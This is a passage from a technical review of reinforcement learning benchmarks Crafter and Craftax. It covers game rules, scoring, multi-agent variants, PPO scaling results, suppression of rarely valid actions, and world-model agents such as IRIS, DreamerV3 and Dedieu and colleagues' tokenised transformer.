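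Matthews and colleagues expect the plant bug to have had little effect, because agents so rarely eat plants. That is reasonable for returns, but anyone comparing Crafter scores should check which version produced them. Plants can't fully explain why the PPO agent's score dropped from 15.6% to 10.7% when Dedieu and colleagues rebuilt it for Craftax-Classic. Even if its success rate for eating plants had fallen from 100% to zero, the score would have dropped only to 12.5%.

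### The nine floors of full Craftax

In full Craftax, the player starts on the surface and climbs down through eight more floors, each a new random map of 48 by 48 cells. The view is 11 cells wide and 9 high, about half a percent of the whole world. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) contains the most detailed description of the rules, written for a language model that had to judge which tasks help an agent learn others.

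The ladder down from the surface is always open. On each of the next seven floors, the player has to kill eight hostile creatures to open the ladder. The table numbers the floors from zero, as in the game's observation.

| Floor | Surroundings | Hostile creatures | What is new for the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Overworld | Crafter's landscape, on a smaller map | Zombie, skeleton | Finding the ladder down |
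| 1. Dungeon | Lit rooms, chests, fountains | Orc soldier, orc mage | A bow in the first chest |
| 2. Gnomish Mines | Dark caves with all five ores | Gnome warrior, gnome archer | Torches needed to see |
| 3. Sewers | Lit rooms with water | Lizard, kobold | A spell book; a table for ice enchantments |
| 4. Vault | Lit rooms, chests, fountains | Knight, archer | Enemies that block half of physical damage; a second book; a table for fire enchantments |
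| 5. Troll Mines | Dark caves rich in ore | Troll, deep thing | An enemy that lives in water and usually has to be shot |
| 6. Fire Realm | Lava, fire trees | Pigman, fire elemental | Enemies that only ice damage hurts much |
| 7. Ice Realm | Dark and frozen | Frost troll, ice elemental | Enemies that only fire damage hurts much; no animals to eat |
| 8. Graveyard | Dark, with graves | All of the above, in waves | The Necromancer |

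Good equipment requires resources from underground. Zabounidis and colleagues report that, on the surface, iron is 1.5 times rarer than in Craftax-Classic and diamonds are five times rarer. A map may contain no diamonds. A diamond pickaxe takes three diamonds, a sword takes two, and each of the four pieces of armour takes three, for a total of 17. The player also needs wood and coal to make torches for the dark caves of floor 2, but the next trees after the surface are on floor 6.

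### What the new mechanics are meant to test

Craftax has 19 kinds of creature, up from three in Crafter. Matthews and colleagues wanted this variety to force agents to keep exploring, since a tactic that works on one enemy may be useless against another. Damage can be physical, fire or ice, and each creature blocks a certain percentage of each type. For example, a pigman has 20 health points and blocks 90% of physical damage and all fire damage. A diamond sword, the best in the game, does 8 points of physical damage, but only 0.8 gets through. A player who hasn't improved any attributes therefore needs 25 hits to kill a pigman. An ice enchantment adds 4 points of ice damage to the sword, which reduces that to five hits.

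The pigman's blow does 3 points of physical damage and 5 of fire damage. A player starts with 9 health points, so without armour a second blow is fatal. A full set of diamond armour blocks 80% of the physical damage, and fire enchantments on all four pieces block 80% of the fire damage. Together they reduce the blow from 8 points to 1.6.

The player has to prepare for this fight several floors in advance. The ice enchantment needs a sapphire, which the player can mine on floor 2, and 9 points of mana, or magical energy, the most a starting player can hold. The enchantment table is on floor 3, but the enemies that make it valuable are on floor 6. Spells are an alternative, but each book teaches either fireball or iceball at random, so the player can't know which will come first.

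The attributes are meant to test long-term reasoning. The player receives one experience point for entering each new floor and can spend it on dexterity, strength or intelligence. Strength increases health and sword damage, intelligence strengthens magic, and dexterity makes arrows stronger and slows hunger. Each attribute starts at 1 and goes up to 5, so maximising all three would take twelve points, but the game offers only eight. An agent that spends its points on strength may do well for several floors and then struggle against enemies that block nearly all physical damage.

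Matthews and colleagues included chests and potions to test whether an agent can adapt within a single episode, which they call in-context learning. An ordinary chest has a 20% chance of containing a tool or weapon, and an agent that finds a very good one early should change its plans. Potions come in six colours. One restores 8 points of health, another takes away 3, and two similar pairs affect mana and energy. At the start of every episode, the game shuffles which colour has which effect, with 720 possible arrangements. An agent therefore can't learn during training that red potions heal. It has to try a potion, notice what changed, and remember the result until it finds another of the same colour.

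The boss fight tests whether an agent can use what it has learned in a new setting. It has eight rounds, each with a pair of enemies from an earlier floor that do 1.5 times their usual damage. The player can't harm the boss, the Necromancer, until the whole wave is dead. Interacting with the Necromancer once then starts the next round, and the eighth interaction ends the game.

These are good tests in principle, but an agent's total reward doesn't isolate the abilities they target. For example, only one achievement involves potions, and an agent earns it by drinking any potion, even a harmful one. Spending experience points earns no direct reward. Using potions or points well affects the reward only if it helps the agent survive and get further. Most of the new mechanics also matter mainly on floors that agents seldom reach. In the original experiments, agents hardly ever got to floor 2,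 so their results are almost no evidence of how they would handle enchantments or the boss.

### Observations, actions and rewards

The symbolic observation in Craftax is a list of 8,268 numbers, compared with 1,345 in Craftax-Classic. Most describe the 99 visible cells, with separate entries for each cell's ground type, any item or creature on it, and its light level. The game blanks out cells that are too dark to see. The remaining numbers describe the player's condition and inventory. Craftax also provides observations as 110-by-130-pixel images or as text.

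Craftax has 43 actions, compared with 17 in Crafter. As in Crafter, an impossible action wastes a step. This causes a problem for actions that are rarely useful, which Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) examine in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. For example, "descend" works only on a ladder. Early in training, the agent tries it almost everywhere else, gets nothing for it, and becomes less likely to choose it. Because the same network handles all situations, the agent also becomes less likely to descend when it is on a ladder. In their experiment, the probability of descending when it was possible began at 2.3% (1 in 43), fell below 0.01% within 50 million steps, and stayed below 1% for over 100 million steps. When they prevented the agent from choosing impossible actions, the probability never collapsed.

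The rewards also differ from Crafter's. Achievements are worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points depending on difficulty, because agents had learned to avoid the dungeon when every achievement earned the same reward. Each point of health gained or lost still adds or subtracts 0.1.

| Tier | Points each | Achievements | Total | Examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Basic | 1 | 25 | 25 | All 22 from Crafter; making a torch |
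| Intermediate | 3 | 18 | 54 | Entering the dungeon; finding the bow |
| Advanced | 5 | 15 | 75 | Entering the sewers; learning a spell |
| Very advanced | 8 | 9 | 72 | Defeating a pigman; entering the graveyard |
| **All** | | **67** | **226** | |

Matthews and colleagues say in their paper and on their project page that there are 65 achievements, but the paper lists 67. The higher number must be right, because the points for all 67 add up to the published maximum of 226, which the package page for version 1.7.0 still uses. The last two entries, for defeating a knight and an archer, are worth five points each, so the maximum would be 216 without them. Perhaps the designers added them late and forgot to update the count. The miscount doesn't affect published percentages, which depend only on the maximum score.

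Craftax results are normally reported as a percentage of the maximum return, 226, rather than as the geometric mean used in Crafter. All of Crafter's achievements together are worth less than 10% of that maximum. An agent that completes all 25 basic achievements, enters the dungeon, opens a chest and finds the bow scores 34 points, or 15%.

Matthews and colleagues set two challenges, both with symbolic observations. Craftax-1B allows a billion steps and is meant for research on exploration, long-term planning and continual learning. Craftax-1M keeps Crafter's limit of a million steps and is useful mainly because an experiment can finish in seconds. The best results on the official scoreboard are 19.5% for Craftax-1B and 6.6% for Craftax-1M. An episode can last 100,000 steps, ten times as long as in Crafter, and a successful game typically takes tens of thousands.

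### Versions for several players

Since one person can complete Craftax alone, simply adding more players doesn't force them to cooperate. Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Craftax*, therefore made two versions. Craftax-MA keeps the original rules and allows any number of agents. Craftax-Coop has three agents who can't get far without each other:

- The Miner is the only one who can make pickaxes, place stones and make torches.
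- The Forager is the only one who can collect water, hunt animals and grow crops.
- The Warrior does double damage and is the only one who can use a bow or make swords better than wood.

To make a stone sword, for example, the Warrior has to ask the Miner for stone. The request stays open for ten steps, and the Miner has to choose the action for giving to the Warrior within that time. The two can trade at any distance. Players can also hurt each other by accident and revive dead teammates, and the episode ends only when all three are dead. The team shares all rewards, which total at most 581.

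Al Omari and colleagues trained their agents for a billion steps. In Craftax-MA they used MAPPO, a version of PPO in which each agent acts on its own view but the critic receives information about the whole game during training. The agents earned less than 15% of the maximum regardless of group size, and the average return per agent fell as the group grew. The fall was smaller when each agent received only its own rewards. This suggests that shared rewards were part of the problem, because an agent can't easily tell whether its own actions or a teammate's earned them. Competition for resources also contributed, since larger groups collected fewer per agent.

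In Craftax-Coop, MAPPO finished with a similar return to independent PPO, in which each agent learns separately, and PQN, which learns the values of actions. MAPPO's return was the lowest of the three, although its agents traded the most and its Warrior learned to make stone swords, which the PQN agents didn't. More cooperation thus didn't lead to a higher return, though the ranking is uncertain with only three runs per method.

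Most of the trained agents died of hunger or thirst. Only the Forager can fetch food and water, and the loss of health from not sharing them comes many steps later. When Al Omari and colleagues added a small immediate reward for gaining food and water, and a penalty for losing them, returns rose noticeably. Another four billion steps of MAPPO training helped much less, adding only 2% of the maximum reward, and the agents still reached the Gnomish Mines in fewer than 2% of episodes.

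With fixed roles, agents can learn one routine for cooperating and use it in every game. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this drawback with ALEM, which builds on Craftax-Coop. For each new world, ALEM randomizes which rocks, buildings and enemies require teamwork, how many agents each one needs, and whether those agents must act at the same time or one after another. Any agent can attempt a specialist's job, but on the hardest setting a non-specialist succeeds only 10% of the time. The agents can also send each other messages.

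The best team of trained agents reached 18% of the maximum reward on the hardest setting after three billion steps. Three of the researchers played one game on that setting and reached 22.1% in 455 steps, and none of them died.

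## How far does training on the game's reward get?

The simplest way to train an agent for these games is to run PPO on the game's own reward for as long as the computing budget allows. In Craftax-Classic, the resulting agent reliably does nearly everything except collect diamonds and eat plants. In full Craftax, the best agents of 2026 earn about a fifth of the maximum return and spend most episodes on the first two of the nine floors.

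### Craftax-Classic from 100,000 to 100 billion steps

Naderi and colleagues trained one PPO agent on Craftax-Classic for 100 billion steps, 100,000 times Crafter's official budget. The agent received symbolic observations and had no memory. The table gives its success rates, in percent, for some achievements. The last column is the sum of the rates for all 22, or the average number of achievements per episode.

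| Training steps | Wood | Stone | Stone pickaxe | Iron | Iron sword | Iron pickaxe | Diamond | Eat plant | Achievements per episode |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 44.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 million | 89.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 million | 100 | 76.8 | 20.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| 100 million | 100 | 97.4 | 92.8 | 76.5 | 45.8 | 35.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 |
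| 1 billion | 100 | 100 | 98.3 | 93.4 | 90.1 | 74.4 | 14.9 | 3.3 | 19.1 |
| 10 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 96.6 | 30.5 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| 100 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94.4 | 41.7 | 52.8 | 20.8 |

At a million steps, the agent played about as well as Hafner's PPO agent did in 2021. Over the next 99 million steps, it learned to mine iron and began to make iron tools. After that, each tenfold increase in training added fewer achievements per episode: 1.8, then 1.2, then 0.5.

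The last rows come from very few episodes, because each row is a single entry in the training log. Every percentage in the final row is a multiple of 1/36, so the 41.7% for diamonds is probably 15 episodes out of 36. With so few episodes, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 27% to 58%, and the rise from 30.5% may be noise. The rise for plants, from about 12 episodes in 59 to 19 in 36, is too large to dismiss as noise. A much better measurement exists for the agent at 10 billion steps, which collected a diamond in 35.0% of 10,000 fresh episodes and ate a plant in about 19%.

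These numbers are consistent with the 2024 claim by Matthews and colleagues that PPO reaches about 90% of the maximum return in a billion steps. An agent that completes the twenty easier achievements in every episode, but never collects a diamond or eats a plant, earns 20 of the 22 points, or 91%, before any penalty for lost health. The detailed results behind the claim come from a PPO agent with recurrent memory, a network that carries a summary of the past from step to step. That agent collected diamonds fairly often but ate plants very rarely. When Zabounidis and colleagues trained similar agents for their 2026 study of rarely valid actions, the recurrent one averaged a return of 19.8, or 90%, and the one without memory averaged 19.2, or 87%. Naderi's agent, with 19.1 achievements at a billion steps, is also consistent with the claim.

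An agent can learn the two hardest achievements in fewer than 100 billion steps. In the *SCALAR* experiments of Zabounidis and colleagues, a recurrent PQN agent collected diamonds in 46.9% of episodes and ate plants in 55.3% after a billion steps. However, all the agents in those experiments also received the relative positions of important objects, which makes the game easier. The choice of algorithm still had a large effect. Recurrent PPO collected diamonds in 40.9% of episodes and never ate a plant, while PPO without memory collected diamonds in 35.4% and ate plants in 23.9%.

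### Full Craftax: a fifth of the maximum

In the original billion-step experiments on full Craftax, PPO quickly learned most of the basic achievements, and with recurrent memory it learned more of the intermediate ones. Adding a reward for novelty didn't raise the return. Matthews and colleagues state on their project page that no agent completed any achievement in the two hardest tiers.

Later agents with better memory have done better. The table combines results from the study of rarely valid actions with results from *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested every agent on over 10,000 episodes. All these agents chose freely among the 43 actions. Floor 2 is the Gnomish Mines.

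| Agent | Steps | Return | Share of maximum | Episodes reaching floor 2 | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| PPO, no memory | 1 billion | 26.9 | 11.9% | not given | Zabounidis and colleagues |
| PPO, recurrent | 1 billion | 36.7 | 16.2% | not given | Zabounidis and colleagues |
| PPO, recurrent layers and transformer | 1 billion | 43.9 | 19.4% | not given | Zabounidis and colleagues |
| PPO, transformer | 1 billion | 36.6 | 16.2% | 0.5% | Zhu and colleagues |
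| PPO, transformer | 2 billion | 41.9 | 18.5% | 5.4% | Zhu and colleagues |
| PPO, transformer, with curriculum | 2 billion | 46.7 | 20.7% | 26.4% | Zhu and colleagues |

A transformer uses stored representations of earlier steps (128 in Zhu's agents), whereas a recurrent network compresses the past into one running summary. The agent in the last row had the same transformer as the two above it, but hand-written rules changed its training. They often started it partway through the game, with equipment and progress like those it had reached before, and added a bonus for completing a chosen achievement. The test used the normal game from the beginning. Zhu and colleagues also quote a return of 48.6 for an agent trained with a curriculum written by a very large language model.

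None of this has taken agents far down. *CODE-SHARP* (2026), a paper on automatic skill discovery, reports that no trained algorithm had got beyond the first four floors by February. In Zhu's final tests that October, no agent earned an eight-point achievement in more than 180,000 episodes. Most of the curriculum's advantage over plain PPO came from three-point achievements, such as entering the mines and fighting there. Five-point achievements, which include entering the sewers on floor 3, contributed less than 0.2 points.

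It is unclear how much further training on the ordinary game would help. In 2024, Matthews and colleagues trained recurrent PPO for ten billion steps, but the return barely improved and the agents still didn't enter the mines. In both the one-billion-step and the ten-billion-step runs, the return climbed faster near the end, starting from about the same level, so the climb can't be due to the extra experience. Matthews and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which shrinks towards the end of a run. A rising curve at the end of a billion steps is therefore weak evidence that the agent would have kept improving.

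Zhu's transformer agents, by contrast, gained 5.3 points between one and two billion steps, and reached the mines about eleven times as often. They used a different kind of memory from the 2024 agents, but no experiment has isolated what made the difference. The 2024 result is best read as a limit of one configuration, not of PPO in general. Testing this at larger scale is also becoming faster. In *craftax.cu autocuda results*, brycelelbach (2026) measured 3.0 million training steps per second with a version of the game written directly for graphics processors. At that speed, ten billion steps take less than an hour.

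### What a distant reward is worth

With the discount factor of 0.99 that Naderi and colleagues use, eating a plant that needs about 600 steps to ripen is worth this much at the moment of planting:

$$0.99^{600} \approx 0.0024$$

At planting, the discounted value of eating the plant is about 0.2% of a reward. Losing a single health point reduces the reward by 0.1, roughly forty times as much, so under this discounting, securing the plant does not seem worth the risk of one zombie bite. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Zhu and colleagues use, the plant would be worth 0.55 at planting. The drawback of a higher factor is that the critic has to predict everything that may happen over roughly a thousand steps instead of a hundred.

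Discounting isn't the only thing that weakens the signal. PPO judges an action by adding up the critic's surprises after it:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Each δ is the difference between what the critic predicted and what it estimates one step later, including any reward. The setting λ reduces the weight of later δs, because they may have little to do with the action. Naderi and colleagues use λ = 0.8, so the weight is multiplied by 0.792 at each step and is below 1% after twenty. They also collect experience in stretches of only 64 steps. An action taken 600 steps before a reward can therefore get credit only indirectly. The critic first has to learn that the situation just before the reward is valuable, then the one before that, and so on back to the action.

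Partial observability can break this chain. An unripe plant looks the same on its first day as just before it ripens. If the player walks five cells away, the plant disappears from view, and a critic without memory cannot tell whether anything was planted.

These obstacles slow learning but don't rule it out, since Naderi's agent eventually learned to eat plants in a large share of its episodes with a discount factor of 0.99. Memory alone doesn't solve the problem either. In full Craftax, the recurrent PPO agent of Matthews and colleagues ignored plants entirely. It also killed fewer zombies as training went on, because zombies live on the surface and the dungeon offered more reward.

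### Why agents unlearn actions they will need later

Usually only five to eight of Craftax's 43 actions can have an effect. Zabounidis and colleagues explain mathematically why agents become less likely to choose a rarely valid action, such as "descend", before they have had much chance to use it.

Suppose the network turns a situation *s* into a list of features φ(*s*), and each action *a* has its own list of weights *w*ₐ. The action's score is the product zₐ(*s*) = φ(*s*)·*w*ₐ, and the policy chooses it with probability

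$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a(s)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(s)}}$$

Let *A*(*s*, *a*) be the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that situation. On average, one update with learning rate η changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_a = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[\pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)\, \phi(s)\right]$$

Until an agent stands on a ladder, every attempt to descend wastes a step. These attempts have a negative advantage, so the update moves the weights for "descend" away from the features of every place the agent has visited. A ladder scene *s*\* shares many of those features, such as the surrounding terrain and the inventory, so the score of "descend" falls there too.

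Call the total fall after *T* updates *K*ₜ. In the simplified model, the changes to all the scores add up to zero, so the other actions rise as this one falls. If all *n* scores start at zero, the sum in the denominator starts at *n* and cannot drop below it. This gives the bound

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

PPO normally includes a small bonus for keeping the policy random, which should protect rare actions. With a bonus of strength β and a largest reward of *r*, the theorem guarantees that a rare action's probability stays above e^(−*r*/(β(1−γ))). But for β = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1, as in Naderi's experiment, that minimum is e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero.

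The proof assumes that an invalid action is worse than the best valid one, but it doesn't follow that the action is worse than the policy's average, which the argument requires. Next to lava, for instance, a failed attempt to descend is worse than walking away, but it can be better than average if the policy often steps into the lava. The argument works if one assumes directly that the action is worse than average in the situations the agent has visited, which is plausible for most wasted steps. Zabounidis and colleagues call the decline exponential, but the bound is exponential in the accumulated fall *K*ₜ, and each update adds less to *K*ₜ as the action becomes rarer in the situations the agent visits.

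The experiments support the mechanism but suggest that it accounts for only a small part of the problem. Zabounidis and colleagues compared ordinary training with training under a mask, a set of hand-written rules that removes impossible actions from the agent's choices. After a billion steps of full Craftax, the mask raised the return from 26.9 to 30.4 without memory, from 36.7 to 38.3 with recurrent memory, and from 43.9 to 45.6 with the transformer combination. Some of that gain may come from information in the mask, which shows when a ladder is usable. In Craftax-Classic, where a larger share of actions is valid at any moment, the mask changed returns by at most 0.6 points, and one agent did slightly worse with it.

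In a MiniHack corridor, the probability that agents chose "open door" at a closed door fell from 9% to below 0.1% without an action mask, but they still learned to solve the corridor. Suppressing an action in this way seems to delay learning more than prevent it. Suppression cannot explain why trained agents stay out of the mines in Craftax, because most of them use the ladder from the surface in nearly every episode.

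Agents trained with a mask also come to depend on it. When the researchers removed it, the return fell to −0.9, the result for a player who dies without a single achievement. To avoid this, they trained the network to predict which actions were valid as a side task. With the true mask still in place, the best such agent reached 48.8, or 21.6% of the maximum. Using its own predictions instead of the mask's hand-written rules, it reached 43.2, slightly less than the 43.9 from ordinary training.

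### Planning, searching, remembering or surviving?

An agent that fails to get a diamond or reach floor 2 might not know which step comes next, or it might fail to find what it needs, forget where it saw it, or die on the way. The experiments make some of these explanations more likely than others.

In Craftax-Classic, Naderi's agent mostly learned to order the tasks that lead to a diamond. By 10 billion steps, it made an iron pickaxe in 96.6% of episodes, which means it had completed every requirement for a diamond except finding one. The agent showed one sign of poor priorities earlier in training. At a billion steps, it made an iron sword in 90.1% of episodes but an iron pickaxe in only 74.4%. The two require the same materials and earn the same reward, but only the pickaxe makes a diamond possible. An agent that planned for the diamond would presumably make the pickaxe first when it had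 only one piece of iron.

Much of the difficulty of collecting diamonds in full Craftax is finding them. Each stone cell on the surface has a 0.1% chance of being a diamond, so even a surface made entirely of stone would contain only two or three. Diamonds are five times as common in the Gnomish Mines, but most agents never get there. Matthews and colleagues trained agents on maps edited by randomly swapping pairs of tiles, with one tile in each pair near the player's starting point. The swaps could make diamonds easier to find. The agents collected diamonds in more than 30% of episodes on the edited maps and 7% on ordinary ones, although the skills involved were the same. However, the training algorithm had selected which edited maps to keep, so those maps may have been easier in other ways.

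In full Craftax, the recurrent agent's return was 9.8 points higher than the memoryless agent's, and the transformer combination added another 7.2. In Craftax-Classic, all three returns were within 0.6 points of one another. This suggests that memory matters more in a world with several floors, but the networks also differ in other ways. A cleaner test would keep the network fixed and change only what the agent can see. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes a version of Craftax for this purpose that hides the inventory, so the agent has to remember what it is carrying. Agents that receive the full symbolic observation provide the upper limit for comparison.

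To reach floor 2, an agent mainly has to fight and survive. In the *SCALAR* experiments, a transformer agent trained with PPO entered the dungeon on floor 1 in 96.5% of episodes, so it could find and use the first ladder. It opened the ladder to floor 2 in only 0.4% of episodes, because that requires killing eight creatures, and it never reached floor 2. None of the six agents trained with standard methods opened that ladder in more than 1.9% of episodes. An orc's blow removes three of the player's nine health points, so three blows are fatal without armour or time to heal.

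This is probably due more to a lack of practice than to a limit on what the networks can learn. In an ordinary episode, the agent takes about 500 steps to reach the dungeon and often dies soon afterwards. Zabounidis and colleagues found that their skill-learning system spent almost none of its training on killing the eight orcs or entering the mines when every episode began on the surface. Restarting often from saved states just before the skill it was learning raised that share to over 60%. The system reached the mines in 9.1% of episodes with restarts and 1.3% without.

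The results of Zhu and colleagues support the same conclusion. After two billion training steps, their plain PPO agents entered the mines in 1,668 of 30,720 test episodes and never killed a gnome warrior there. Agents trained with the curriculum, using the same network and number of steps, killed a gnome warrior in 77% of the episodes in which they entered the mines. The network could evidently learn to win these fights when its training included enough of them.

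Even with the curriculum, how soon an agent learned to kill warriors depended heavily on luck. At one billion steps, one of the first three runs killed a warrior in 68.5% of its visits to the mines, while the other two did so in about 1%. By two billion steps, all three were between 75% and 79%. In a second set of three runs, one agent still hadn't killed a warrior by the end. Long stretches without success followed by rapid improvement are typical of an exploration problem, where the hard part is getting the first few successes. The return hardly reflected these differences. At one billion steps, the run that had already learned to fight had the lowest return of the first three.

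In Craftax-Classic, some of the remaining failures come from the reward rather than a lack of ability. After 10 billion training steps, 69% of the episodes played by Naderi and colleagues' agent ended in lava, often before it had found a diamond. They trained another agent for the same number of steps with an extra penalty of 2 points for dying. Its episodes no longer ended in lava, and it was much better at collecting diamonds and eating plants.

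## Can a learned world model make a million steps enough?

After a million steps of Craftax-Classic, the PPO agent of Naderi and colleagues completed about five achievements per episode. The best agents that learn a world model now complete 16 or 17 after the same number of steps, a level the PPO agent took roughly a hundred million steps to reach. The world model accounts for only part of the gain, because a better-designed model-free agent reaches about 13. A million steps is enough to match the average human return, but not yet the human score, which depends more on rare achievements.

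### Learning in imagination

PPO learns only from what its current policy has just done, so it discards each batch of experience after brief use. A world model can learn from much older experience, because the rules of the game stay the same when the policy changes. Once the model predicts well, the agent can practise inside it, which researchers call learning in imagination, without using up steps in the real game.

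The agent of Dedieu and colleagues repeats four steps until it has used up its million:

1. It plays 48 copies of the real game for 96 steps each and stores the images, actions and rewards. The store holds the latest 128,000 observations.
2. It updates the policy with PPO on the 4,608 steps it has just played.
3. It trains the world model on 20-step stretches from the store. Given the images and actions so far, the model has to predict the next image, whether a reward arrives and whether the episode ends.
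4. It picks 48 stored images as starting points. From each one, the policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next image, the policy responds to that prediction, and so on for 20 steps. PPO then updates the policy as if all this had happened in the game. The agent repeats this step 150 times before it returns to real play.

So each round adds 144,000 imagined steps to 4,608 real ones. Over a full run, the agent practises on about 25 million imagined steps, but only the million real steps count toward the benchmark's budget. The imagined steps add computing time, and this agent took almost 13 hours to train, while the best model-free agent in the same experiments took 15 minutes.

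Imagined play has to be short because errors build up. The model predicts each image from the previous one, so a tree that disappears from one image stays missing in later ones. Twenty steps was also the most that fit in the memory of eight H100 GPUs.

The predicted rewards are imperfect too. Dedieu and colleagues got better results when the model predicted only whether an achievement reward arrived, leaving out the small rewards for health. Even then, the starting image doesn't show which achievements the player has already unlocked, so the model can at best learn the average outcome.

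The survey *World Models* (2026) describes other ways agents can use a learned model. Some differentiate through the model to calculate how a change in the policy would alter the predicted rewards. Others search through possible futures before each move, as a chess program does. Dedieu and colleagues decided against search because it would mean running a large network many times before every action.

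### DreamerV3, IRIS and Δ-IRIS

SimPLe, an early success with images, alternated between playing real Atari games and playing inside its learned model of them. According to *World Models*, it did 2.1 times as well as Rainbow after 100,000 steps. SimPLe predicted pixels. The Dreamer agents instead compress each image into a short list of variables, predict how that list will change, and train the policy on the predicted lists.

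Compression makes prediction easier but can lose small details that an agent needs. In *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, Burchi and Timofte (2025) examined the images that DreamerV3 reconstructs from its compressed descriptions of Crafter. In the worst reconstructions of 1,024 test frames, diamonds and skeletons' arrows had disappeared, and an agent can't walk towards a diamond that is missing from its description of the scene.

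*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* introduced IRIS, which turns each image into a small set of discrete codes, called tokens. A transformer then predicts the next image one token at a time, much as a language model predicts text. Δ-IRIS uses fewer tokens by encoding only what has changed since the previous image.

The table gives the results at a million steps that Dedieu and colleagues collected. Most come from the original Crafter, not from Craftax-Classic.

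| Agent | Game | Return (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| IRIS | Crafter | 25.0 | 6.7 |
| Δ-IRIS | Crafter | 35.0 | 9.3 |
| DreamerV3, published result | Crafter | 53.2 | 14.5 |
| DreamerV3, rerun by Dedieu and colleagues | Craftax-Classic | 47.2 | not given |
| DreamerV3 with Curious Replay | Crafter | not given | 19.4 |

Curious Replay changes which stored experiences the world model trains on. The published DreamerV3 figures are for a network with 201 million parameters. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports only 7.8% on Crafter, averaged over three runs, for the 12-million-parameter version. Other settings may explain some of the difference, but the 14.5% score does not apply to every version of DreamerV3.

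### A stronger agent without a world model

Dedieu and colleagues first improved the model-free agent, starting from Moon and colleagues' PPO baseline, which had a return of 46.9%. A larger network and a recurrent memory raised the return to 55.5% and the score to 16.8%, already enough to beat DreamerV3.

The larger network helps only if the agent also has a memory. Without one, the larger network's return was 41.8%, lower than the small network's. Memory helps even with a smaller network, where the return was 51.4%. The memory also had to be small. It passes on 256 numbers alongside the 8,192 that describe the current image, which forces it to keep only what the image doesn't already show.

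This well-built model-free agent is the right baseline for the world model. The world model's eventual 67.4% is 12 points higher, but without this comparison it would look like a gain of 20 points over model-free learning.

### What made the world model useful

The first version with a world model failed by that measure. It combined the improved policy network with a world model like that of IRIS, trained the policy only on imagined play, and reached 31.9%. Dedieu and colleagues then added four changes one after another.

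| Agent | Return (%) | Score (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model-free | 55.5 | 16.8 | 0.25 |
| World model, imagined play only | 31.9 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| + real play | 43.4 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| + separate patches | 58.9 | 19.4 | 12.4 |
| + nearest-neighbour tokeniser | 65.0 | 25.6 | 22.1 |
| + block teacher forcing | 67.4 | 27.9 | 12.7 |

Sutton's Dyna had already trained on both real and imagined play, but IRIS and the Dreamer agents dropped the real play. When the researchers removed real play from their finished agent's training, its return fell from 67.4% to 55.0%, about the level of the model-free agent.

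Imagined play starts only after 200,000 real steps, because the policy would learn bad behavior from an untrained world model. Without this warm-up, the average return over ten runs was 33.5%, with a standard error of 10.1 points, or a standard deviation of about 32. Runs can vary that much around such an average only if roughly half of them collapse and the others train almost normally. Even with the warm-up, the return dips temporarily when imagined play begins.

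The Craftax-Classic image is 63 by 63 pixels and consists of 81 tiles, each 7 by 7 pixels. IRIS encodes the whole image without regard to tile boundaries, using a VQ-VAE, a network that learns its own dictionary of image parts. Dedieu and colleagues cut the image along the tile boundaries and encoded each patch separately. This produced the largest single gain, 15.6 points.

They then replaced the learned dictionary with a simple list of patches. For a patch with pixel values *p* and a list of entries *e*₁ to *e*ₖ, the token *q* is

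$$q = \begin{cases} \arg\min_i \lVert p - e_i \rVert^2 & \text{if } \min_i \lVert p - e_i \rVert^2 \le \tau \\ K+1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The tokeniser finds the most similar patch on the list and uses its number. If the two patches differ by more than the threshold τ, set at 0.75, the tokeniser adds the new patch to the list as entry *K* + 1. The list can hold 4,096 entries, far more than there are kinds of tile, because darkness and noise make the same tile look different.

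Entries never change once they are on the list, so the transformer doesn't have to relearn its predictions as it would with a VQ-VAE. A VQ-VAE keeps adjusting its dictionary during training, so a code that stood for a tree may later stand for something slightly different.

**Block teacher forcing.** In teacher forcing, the usual way to train a transformer, the network predicts each token from the true tokens before it. For the token in cell *i* of the next image, these include the cells of that same image that come earlier in the sequence:

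$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TF}} = \sum_{t}\sum_{i=1}^{81} \log p\left(q_{t+1}^{i} \mid q_{1:t},\, q_{t+1}^{1:i-1},\, a_{1:t}\right)$$

Here *q*₁:ₜ stands for all the tokens up to time *t*, and *a*₁:ₜ for the actions. During imagined play there are no true tokens, so the transformer has to build on its own guesses, and an early mistake affects the rest of the image. Block teacher forcing removes the middle term:

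$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BTF}} = \sum_{t}\sum_{i=1}^{81} \log p\left(q_{t+1}^{i} \mid q_{1:t},\, a_{1:t}\right)$$

The transformer now predicts all 81 cells at once from the past alone. The return rose by 2.5 points, and training time fell by almost half.

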